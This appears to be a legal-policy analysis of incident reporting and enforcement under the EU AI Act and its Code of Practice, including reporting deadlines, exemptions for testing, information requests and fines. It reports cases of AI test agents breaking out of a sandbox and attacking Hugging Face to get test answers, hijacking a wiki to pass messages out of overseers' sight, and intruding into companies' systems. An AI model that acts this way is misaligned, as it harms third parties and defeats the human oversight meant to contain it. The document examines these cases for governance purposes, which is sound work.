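The incident report that Article 55 requires "without undue delay" must also cover possible corrective measures and, where appropriate, go to national authorities as well. The Act does not set a deadline in days, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats this as a gap that makes the duty hard to enforce.

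The definition of a serious incident is in Article 3(49), which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces. It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
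- serious harm to property or the environment.

An event is a serious incident under the Act only if harm has already happened. *AI Act incident notification* describes this as odd in a law otherwise about risk, and adds that the definition refers to AI systems although the duty in Article 55 concerns models. If a model breaks out of its test environment and damages nothing, the escape may alarm the developer without counting as a serious incident.

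Hacking is not on the list, so a break-in counts only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. As an example of an indirect link, the Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 describes a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient only after a later clinical decision, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. That guidance concerns Article 73, a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025), but it is still a reasonable hint of how the AI Office would read the same definition under Article 55.

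Under the 2026 amendments, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own model reports Article 73 incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026). Data protection law can require a further report if an attack exposes personal data. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) concludes that this duty applies even when the attacker is an AI agent that no human directed.

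### The Code's deadlines

Companies that signed the Code of Practice accepted fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, set out in Commitment 9 of the safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them.

| What the incident led to | Initial report due within |
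|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or an unauthorised transfer of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack. This is probably because a cyberattack can spread, so other potential victims benefit more from an early warning.

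In the initial report, the company gives the dates of the incident, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence of the model's involvement. It also describes its response and recommends what the authorities should do. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it should have analysed the root cause, including the inputs the model received, the outputs that led to the harm, and any safeguards that failed.

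An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company therefore has considerable influence over when the 60 days begin, though the four-weekly updates limit how much it can gain by waiting.

Signatories also have to look for incidents outside their own logs, for example in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers. They must tell users and other outsiders how to report a problem. These requirements matter because in 2026 outsiders discovered two of the most important incidents.

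The Code sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over its own. A company could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a break-in that caused none of the four harms in the Act. The argument isn't very convincing, since the drafters are unlikely to have set a deadline for breaches that nobody had to report, but a cautious regulator would want to close the gap.

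The Code also has no separate report for a near miss, which it defines as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Companies mention near misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident that did happen. A developer's models could escape several times without causing harm, and the developer would never have to tell the AI Office through this channel.

The Commission has tried to make reporting less frightening by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes this position but adds that it remains to be seen whether it will hold in practice. The AI Office that reads the report can also investigate the company.

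### What the companies told the Commission in July

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, with its usual filters against cyber misuse switched off. The agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

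Faegre Drinker's *AI briefing frontier AI models gone rogue* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that a Commission official said the next day that both companies had informed the Commission directly before the incidents became public. The companies were going to send more information, and the official left open whether the Commission would follow up formally. At the time, before 2 August, the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to inform it.

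OpenAI's timing appears to meet the Code's standard. HSF Kramer reports that OpenAI said it learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it. If so, the five days began on 16 July at the earliest, and OpenAI briefed the Commission no later than 21 July. But the briefing may not count as a report, and it isn't publicly known whether it contained everything the Code lists. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office later decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal questions.

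It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have reported something earlier. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue, according to TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

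An escape onto the internet with no victim looks like a near miss, and the Code would not have required OpenAI to report a near miss alone. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the agents also got into other third-party environments. If any of those intrusions was serious, OpenAI's duty to report it would depend on when the company learned of it.

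A report in late May would have given the AI Office several weeks' warning before the attack on Hugging Face became public. The Office might not have been able to stop the test, but it could have asked why the test was still running. Apparently nobody at OpenAI asked that forcefully enough.

### The German wiki

In the second OpenAI case, outside researchers found that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months in the spring to pass messages to one another. The agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, called it a case of misalignment, and promised a framework for disclosing such events within weeks.

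OpenAI also filed an incident report with the Commission. Regnier confirmed that it had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. He said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

The date of OpenAI's report to the Commission matters because the legal standard is about delay. TNW reports that Reuters had found OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly. If OpenAI told the Commission as soon as its leadership knew, the private channel worked much as lawmakers intended, but if it waited for the researchers to publish, the report added little. The Commission could release the date without revealing any trade secret, and there seems to be no good reason to withhold it.

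It is also unclear which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so the case doesn't fit any of the four harms in the Act well. Taking over someone else's website might count as a cybersecurity breach under the Code, though perhaps not a serious one. OpenAI may therefore have reported an incident it could have argued was exempt. That would be encouraging, because regulators most need to hear early about unexpected behaviour that does little damage.

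The case also shows how much incident reporting depends on companies noticing what their own models do. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that some of OpenAI's agents had recognised in their written reasoning that they were doing something illegitimate. But a monitoring system that searches millions of such records for suspicious passages can produce far more alerts than staff can follow up, so even an honest company may miss an incident.

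The Scientific Panel told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported because leading developers have inadequate safety and cybersecurity practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article.

### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act if the company has not yet placed the model on the market or put it into service. OpenAI's test of its unreleased model seems to fit this description. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a contained test.

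One reading is that a company tests in real-world conditions only if it decides to, so the exemption would still apply to OpenAI, which planned a closed test. The other reading is that the test stopped being closed once the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The first is closer to the ordinary meaning of "testing", but it has the awkward result that a company that carefully plans a real-world test has to follow the Act, while one that loses control of its model does not.

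The second obstacle is Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of general-purpose AI models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A company that has not done this arguably has no duty to document the model, secure it or report incidents.

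This could be decisive in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI says an unreleased internal research model was the main driver of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 to a few partners in June. If that limited release placed Sol on the EU market, neither exemption still covered it, even though the attack began in a test.

The Code's glossary generally counts versions of a model with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. It would therefore be a weak answer for OpenAI to say that it was testing a special version of Sol with its filters switched off. The same reasoning would apply to any Claude model in Anthropic's tests that the company was already selling in the EU.

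*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The hardest future case would be an attack by a research model acting alone, at a company that never intends to sell it.

### Arguments for covering unreleased models

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, long before release. The Code takes a similar approach. Its signatories promise to assess and reduce systemic risks during development, and to continue developing a model only if they find those risks acceptable (Pistillo 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*).

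On this view, weak risk assessment during internal research can itself be a breach. A company that tests a skilled hacking model behind inadequate barriers has failed in its duty before anything escapes, and an escape is only evidence of that failure. The Commission could therefore act without treating an escaped agent as a product launch. Article 52 supports this argument because it can require a company to notify the Commission about a model that is still in training, which suggests that lawmakers did not want every duty to start at release.

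However, Pistillo warns that even if a provider has duties while developing a model the Act covers, this doesn't tell us whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. If OpenAI eventually sells its research model in Europe, the Commission can argue that the company should have managed the model's risks properly from the start of training. This argument is much weaker if OpenAI never sells the model.

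This is a serious problem for incident reporting in particular. A company has to decide within days whether to report an incident, but it may not know for months whether it will release the model, and therefore whether it had a duty to report. By then, a report would come too late to serve as an early warning.

The Commission might get around this by looking at the models a company already sells. If OpenAI uses the same staff, monitoring tools and test environments for all its models, a failure with one casts doubt on its risk assessments for the others. The Commission could investigate those assessments without deciding whether the research model falls under the Act.

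Pistillo uses the Act's definitions to make the bolder argument that a company can place a model on the market by using it internally. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Commercial activity has a broad meaning in other EU product rules, one of which includes use in a trader's own business. The Commission's guidelines also give use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

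The Act's preamble limits this argument. Under recital 97, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An assistant that summarises internal meetings would probably be exempt, but a model that writes much of the code in a commercial product might not be.

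Pistillo considers the matter open, but finds it plausible that the Act can cover internal use unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research. Research and testing before a company starts using the model internally would arguably remain exempt under Article 2(8). OpenAI could argue that this exemption applies if it had only been evaluating its research model, but the Commission would have a stronger case if OpenAI's staff were also using it for ordinary work. The Act may also not reach a model used only by employees in San Francisco, since it is difficult to argue that the company has made it available in Europe.

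### The Commission's position and its critics

The Commission told MLex in September that internal use, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. In October a Commission official gave Euronews a somewhat different account. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face, and Euronews noted that the incident had affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

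These statements rest on different legal grounds. In September the Commission focused on what the company had been doing with the model before it escaped, while in October the official focused on the damage afterwards. The Commission may want to keep both arguments available, which is understandable before a first case, but companies need to know now which incidents they have to report.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, rejects the Commission's broader reading. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one the company had put into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told MLex that an agent operating in the real world cannot fall into a "regulatory black hole".

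Scannell seems right about the wording. Placing a model on the market involves supplying it, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke in. Uuk has the better argument about purpose, since the testing exemption makes sense only if tests stay contained. The Commission would probably have a stronger case if it relied on the limits of the exemption, GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier release, or OpenAI's risk assessment, rather than on the idea of an accidental market launch.

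A rule based on effects in the EU would also miss useful warnings. If an American developer's test model attacked a hospital in Ohio, the AI Office would want to know before the company released the model in Europe. Under the October position, the company might not have to report the attack.

Küsters thinks the gap comes from the law's structure, because companies run the most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified commercial ones. He wants the Commission to explain how companies should report incidents from pre-release tests, whether through the Code, guidance on Article 55, or a separate mechanism. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, also wants the Commission to clarify the exemption quickly. He told MLex that assessing incidents case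 by case was "not enough for legal certainty", and that lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption proved too broad.

American law has a similar gap. Arnold and Llerena found that the Hugging Face attack arguably didn't trigger the incident-reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. Three of the four categories of reportable incident in those laws require actual harm, such as injury or very large financial losses. The fourth requires the model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Commission therefore can't count on a mandatory American report to fill the gap in its own rules.

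They propose that governments require companies to report an incident involving a nonpublic model if it reveals unexpected abilities or a safety failure, even if it causes no harm. To keep the burden down, a company could send a short notice first and the details after it has dealt with the problem. They also point out that under a voluntary system, companies that report incidents attract attention, while less cooperative ones avoid it.

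Clearer guidance looks like the EU's best first step. The Commission could ask signatories to the Code to report any escape from a test environment that reaches an outside system, whether or not the model is on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably agree, since they have signed the Code and briefed the Commission in July without being sure they had to. But the guidance could not override Article 2(8), and Meta, which has not signed, could ignore it. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first formal proceedings against the two companies could open in December or January. Those proceedings may give a firmer answer on whether the Act covers unreleased models.

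### Does a restricted release count?

A developer can also give a model only to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. There seems to be no public ruling on whether this places the model on the EU market.

The Act's definitions suggest that it can apply to a model that has not been publicly released, because they do not require the developer to offer the model to everyone. If a bank in Frankfurt uses a restricted model to find flaws in its software, the developer has supplied the model for commercial use in the EU.

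A developer could answer that its partners are only helping to test the model before release, so Article 2(8) still applies. That argument might hold for a few outside experts on short evaluation contracts. It is much less convincing for Project Glasswing, whose members used Mythos to secure real products.

Where partners used the model may therefore matter more than how many partners there were. Most of the early Glasswing members were American, and if none of them used Mythos Preview in the EU, Anthropic can argue that it had not placed the model on the EU market. But some of those companies have large European offices, so the argument would depend on who was allowed to use the model and where. Keeping the model off the EU market would have been harder by June, when Anthropic was expanding the project to more than 15 countries.

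Mythos 5 is an easier case because Anthropic sold the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5. If the AI Office treats the two as versions of one model, as the Code's glossary suggests, Anthropic has to report serious incidents involving either. Mythos Preview had no public version, so its status under the Act depends entirely on its restricted release.

If a restricted release doesn't count as placing a model on the market, a developer can keep its best hacking model with selected customers for a long time without having to report incidents. If it does count, but only when a partner is in the EU, the developer has a reason to exclude European organisations. The Commission could reduce the second problem by confirming that giving a public body such as ENISA access purely for testing doesn't place a model on the market. European defenders could then get early access without triggering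 the full set of duties, though the AI Office would have to negotiate for incident reports in return.

The table shows when the provider of a model with systemic risk has to report a serious incident under Article 55.

| Situation | Duty to report | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| In training or closed testing | Voluntary while the model stays contained, disputed if it escapes | Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, but the Commission considers the Act enforceable if an escape affects the EU market |
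| Used only inside the company | Disputed | The Commission says internal use may count as placing a model on the market |
| Restricted release | Probably compulsory if partners use the model in the EU, otherwise disputed | The definitions do not require a public offer, but the point is untested |
| Public release in the EU | Compulsory | The company has clearly placed the model on the market |

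## Information requests, binding commitments and fines

If a company's own report leaves questions unanswered, the Commission can demand more information. It first did so in late August 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began. By early December it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, but there was no public sign that it had fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

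The formal process can start with a dialogue and move through an information request, a required measure and formal proceedings to a fine. Christoph describes the main powers as designed to escalate in sequence, but the Act seldom requires one step before the next.

### Dialogues and information requests

The AI Office can start with a structured dialogue, but doesn't have to. The European Commission's *Article 91*, the official text on information requests, sets no agenda, format or time limit for the dialogue. But an invitation to one restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine.

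In a formal information request, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and name the possible fines for wrong or misleading answers. It can ask for the documentation that providers must already keep, or for anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. A provider's EU representative can supply the information. Its lawyers can too, but the provider remains responsible if their answer is incomplete.

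An information request works best when officials already know roughly what information exists. The AI Office has a tool that lets people who work with providers report violations securely, and a separate channel for companies that build on the models. The European Commission promises to treat these submissions confidentially. An employee could, for example, tell the Office that a monitoring team had written a report about an escaped agent. Officials could then request that specific report, which would make it much harder for the company to give a vague answer.

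### Required measures and binding commitments

If the answers reveal a problem, the Commission can tell the provider to fix it. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls this "requesting" a measure, but a provider that ignores the request can be liable to a fine. The conditions depend on what the Commission wants:

- It can require a provider to meet the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as documentation and an EU representative, where this is necessary and appropriate.
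- It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if a Commission evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk at EU level.
- It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate.

On a literal reading of the law, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can demand better safeguards for a model, but not before it takes the model off the market. A court would probably still expect good evidence for the more drastic step.

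A second oddity, more important for AI security, is that the first power does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties to assess risks, report incidents and secure the model. If a developer let its agents escape because it tested them carelessly, the Commission could not use this power to order the developer to comply with Article 55. It would have to evaluate the model, restrict it, or pursue a fine for the breach.

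The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Binding commitments may be the most useful part of this route for AI security. A developer could promise to monitor every hacking test live and to keep test agents off the internet, and the Commission would get both changes without proving a breach. But a settlement leaves the legal questions unresolved. If OpenAI settled over the Hugging Face attack, other developers still wouldn't know whether the Act covers their unreleased models.

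Binding commitments are also somewhat weaker than they sound, because Article 101, which governs fines, does not list breaking one as a separate offence. The Commission can reopen a closed case if a company breaks its commitment, but it might still have to prove the original infringement. It should therefore insist on commitments that are easy to check, with dates and evidence that the company must submit.

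### Urgent interim measures

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, sets procedural rules that give the Commission a faster option. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points that way at first sight. The measures can include stopping a provider from putting a model on the market.

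The Commission's power to impose interim measures could face a legal challenge. The Act's articles on information requests, required measures and fines do not mention interim measures, and Article 101 only requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings. A company could therefore argue that the Commission has given itself a new power. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that an interim measure only does this sooner. It is unclear which side would win. The rules also set no maximum duration for an interim measure, and Article 101 does not list ignoring one as a ground for a fine.

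Interim measures seem best suited to a model that is about to reach the European market with strong hacking skills and a poor risk assessment. They would have done little about the incidents in July, because an order to stop selling a model in Europe does not prevent a developer from testing it in the United States.

Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under Article 18, an authority normally has to give a company at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure, unless the case is too urgent.

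### From opening a case to a decision

Before fining a provider, the Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's defence. It starts this process by opening proceedings, which means it thinks the case is worth pursuing, not that it has found a breach. It can send information requests, evaluate a model or require measures before opening proceedings.

After receiving the preliminary findings, the company has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The main reply can be up to 50 pages, with supporting evidence in annexes. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, but it can extend the deadline if the company gives good reasons. Three weeks is not much time to explain months of test logs, but the company will usually have answered several rounds of questions before the findings arrive, so they shouldn't come as a complete surprise.

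If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must formally close the case. It can reopen the case if the company gave it misleading information or if the model's risks have changed significantly.

The Commission has five years from the day the conduct ended to impose a fine. Each step it takes, such as an information request, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. A company therefore gains little by stalling. It can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

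### How large a fine can be

The ceiling is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. These two invented companies show how it works:

| Provider | Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
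| Small developer | €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is, and it would be 30% of a year's turnover for the small developer in the table. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would probably stay well below the maximum for a company of that size. Timing also matters for a fast-growing developer with turnover above €500 million, because the maximum doubles if its turnover doubles in a year.

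The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made, including under the Code of Practice.

The same 3% ceiling applies to a company that ignores an information request or gives false or incomplete answers. Press reports and legal commentaries sometimes give other figures. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters interview published by Dunya News, mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, which is the Act's ceiling for prohibited uses of AI, such as manipulative systems. The law firm summary by WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the correct figure.

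Because the maximum fine is the same for withholding information as for other breaches, a company can't be sure of a smaller fine by staying silent. But the Commission might find it hard to justify a very large fine for a missing document when it doesn't know what the document says. A company with something bad to hide could therefore decide that withholding the document would lead to a smaller fine.

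Daily penalties would deal with stalling better, because the cost would rise until the company replied. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set fines, but it doesn't expressly give the Commission the power to impose them. The procedural rules also mention them, which suggests that the drafters expected the Commission to have that power.

### The first requests in August 2026

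The Commission sent its first information requests in the week of 24 August. They fell into two groups, which some news reports merged.

The Commission sent one group of requests, about security, to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen described these requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure to prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

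The other group dealt with copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

The two groups are easy to confuse because the Commission announced them together. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. According to the Reuters interview, more than 30 companies received questions about safety and security first, and about copyright later. Euractiv's version is more likely to be right because it distinguishes the two groups and explains how the Commission chose the companies. The number of developers that had to answer the security questions is not public.

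The names of the companies that received information requests are not public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen later confirmed to Reuters that Chinese companies had also received requests.

She also told Euractiv that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. This gives companies a reason to cooperate early, since informal talks can spare them a formal demand with a deadline and the threat of a fine. It also makes the requests hard to interpret, because a company that received one may have been uncooperative or may just have had less contact with the AI Office.

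Signatories of the Code of Practice should already have described much of this, including their protections against theft, in their model reports. If some of them received requests anyway, the AI Office presumably found their reports too thin or wanted to compare companies on the same questions. If the requests went mainly to non-signatories, they would look more like the closer scrutiny the Commission had promised those companies.

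It is unclear what happens if a company does not answer. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine. Article 101 does not require a second request, so this may just be how the Commission plans to proceed. Giving a company another chance seems reasonable in the first cases, but the delay would matter if officials were asking about a model about to be released.

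By 9 October Virkkunen was assessing the replies. Nobody has published them or described a change that a company made because of them.

### Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins during their tests that summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

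The second question suggests the Commission was already thinking about jurisdiction. Its officials argue that the Act becomes enforceable if an escaped model affects the EU market, and that effect would be much easier to show if there were a European victim.

On 9 October 2026, Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, which the European Commission had called to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to Constantin, she told the panel that the first information requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that they covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of their models.

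Some accounts don't clearly distinguish the August requests from the October ones. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", which are the topics from August. Bot Mutiny quotes the same words in its article on the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions about the incidents may therefore not all have been new. But the questions about European victims fit only the later requests, so the Commission most likely went back to both companies.

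These requests are the clearest case so far of the Commission using a formal power because voluntary disclosure had fallen short. The Commission hasn't said what was missing, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies held something back. A company that briefs a regulator while still investigating an incident will often leave gaps without meaning to, and it may not know which details the regulator needs.

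### Possible proceedings

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. Citing people familiar with the matter, it said the proceedings could open in December but might be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. As of 6 December there was no public sign that it had opened proceedings.

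The word "investigation" has caused some confusion. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already reported in October that the EU was investigating the two companies. This was true in the ordinary sense that officials were asking questions about a suspected failure. The proceedings Bloomberg described would be a further legal step that can lead to a fine.

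Stanciuc reports that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This looks like the most promising basis for a case, but the Commission would still have to deal with the Act's exemption for research and testing.

The date of the incidents is another difficulty. The companies' duties were already binding in July, but the Commission gained the power to fine only on 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that a fine for earlier conduct would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid much of this argument by focusing on weaknesses that continued after 2 August, such as poor monitoring of tests.

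The answers to the October requests don't have this problem, because they came after the Commission's power to fine began. A case over a misleading answer would also depend less on whether the Act covers unreleased models, although a company might still object that the Commission had no right to ask about models outside the Act. There is no public evidence that either company gave such an answer.

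If proceedings open, binding commitments seem more likely than a large fine. Both companies have signed the Code and answered the requests, and both have an interest in closing the matter. Commitments would give the Commission better containment of test agents without the risk of losing in court over the research exemption. But it would be unfortunate if the settlement remained confidential, because other developers could not learn from it.

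### Who may see documents that companies volunteer

A company that volunteers documents to the Commission may eventually have to let another company's lawyers read them. Under Article 9(2) of the procedural rules, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings agrees that the Commission may disclose them through "access to the file", the right of a company facing a fine to see the evidence in its case. Access begins only after the preliminary findings and does not make the documents public.

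The clause makes little difference to a company under investigation, which already has its own documents, but it matters more to everyone else. If OpenAI explained to the Commission how it isolates its test agents, and the Commission used this to argue that Anthropic's precautions were inadequate, Anthropic's side could see OpenAI's explanation. The same could happen to Hugging Face if it described its security weaknesses to help the Commission understand the attack.

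The rules contain several safeguards for business secrets:

- The accused company itself normally gets only the documents mentioned in the findings, with secrets removed.
- Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, and they may not pass anything on to the company.
- The Commission can require them to read some or all of the documents on its own premises.
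- In exceptional cases, it can withhold or partly redact a document if disclosure would do more harm than the document is worth to the defence.

A company that supplies a document can mark the secrets in it and gets a week to object if the Commission wants to release them anyway. But if the company doesn't justify its secrecy claims when asked, the Commission may assume there are no secrets.

The outside experts are the weakest point in keeping the files confidential. Few people understand frontier AI security well, and those who do are in demand, so an expert who has read a competitor's file may later take a job with the accused company or one of its competitors. Experts who move within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. But they will still remember what they read, and knowing how a developer isolates its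 agents or where its filters are weak could be valuable for years.

Even so, Article 9(2) probably discourages candour only modestly. Documents that the Commission compels a company to produce can also end up in the file, so a company that doesn't volunteer a document keeps it out only if the Commission never asks for it. Companies may still be deterred from sharing the information that regulators most want volunteered, such as a near miss that nobody outside the company has noticed.

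Developers have much more reason to worry that the Commission will use their documents against them than that outside counsel will read the file under strict confidentiality terms. Victims of an attack and independent testers don't face a fine, so Article 9(2) may be their main concern.

It is unclear whether the clause covers documents that companies supplied before proceedings opened, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, although the general rules on access would apply once the Commission put those documents in the file. The Commission could reassure companies with fairly little effort. The AI Office could tell them in advance which material from informal talks it might add to the file. It could also inspect the most sensitive documents at the company without taking copies.

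### The pace of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law, is the closest precedent for how fast a case might move. The Commission enforces it against the largest platforms through similar steps. The first case under the Act to end in a fine was against X, Elon Musk's social network.

| Step | X under the Digital Services Act | OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act |
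|---|---|---|
| Information request | October 2023 | October 2026 |
| Proceedings open | December 2023 | Reportedly December 2026 or January 2027 |
| Preliminary findings | July 2024 | None yet |
| Fine | December 2025, €120 million | None yet |

So far the two cases are moving at a similar speed. In the X case, the Commission opened proceedings about two months after its information request, but took another two years to impose a fine. At that pace, a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028, and both companies would probably have replaced the models involved several times by then.

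Another early case went much faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards as an interim measure. TikTok paused them within days. In August the Commission made TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU binding. TikTok could drop the rewards and keep its main product. An AI developer would lose its main product if it withdrew its flagship model, but not if it agreed to tighter rules for internal tests, so a quick settlement over the summer's incidents seems realistic.

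AI cases may well move more slowly than platform cases. Anyone with an account could see TikTok's rewards, whereas the evidence about an escaped test agent is mostly in the developer's logs. The research exemption also gives AI developers a serious legal argument that X and TikTok did not have. On the other hand, the AI Office had already spent a year in dialogue with providers before its powers began.

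The Commission can also use the platform law directly when an AI tool is part of a large platform. Help Net Security reports that in January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over Grok, xAI's chatbot, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. The law does not help when a model escapes from a laboratory.

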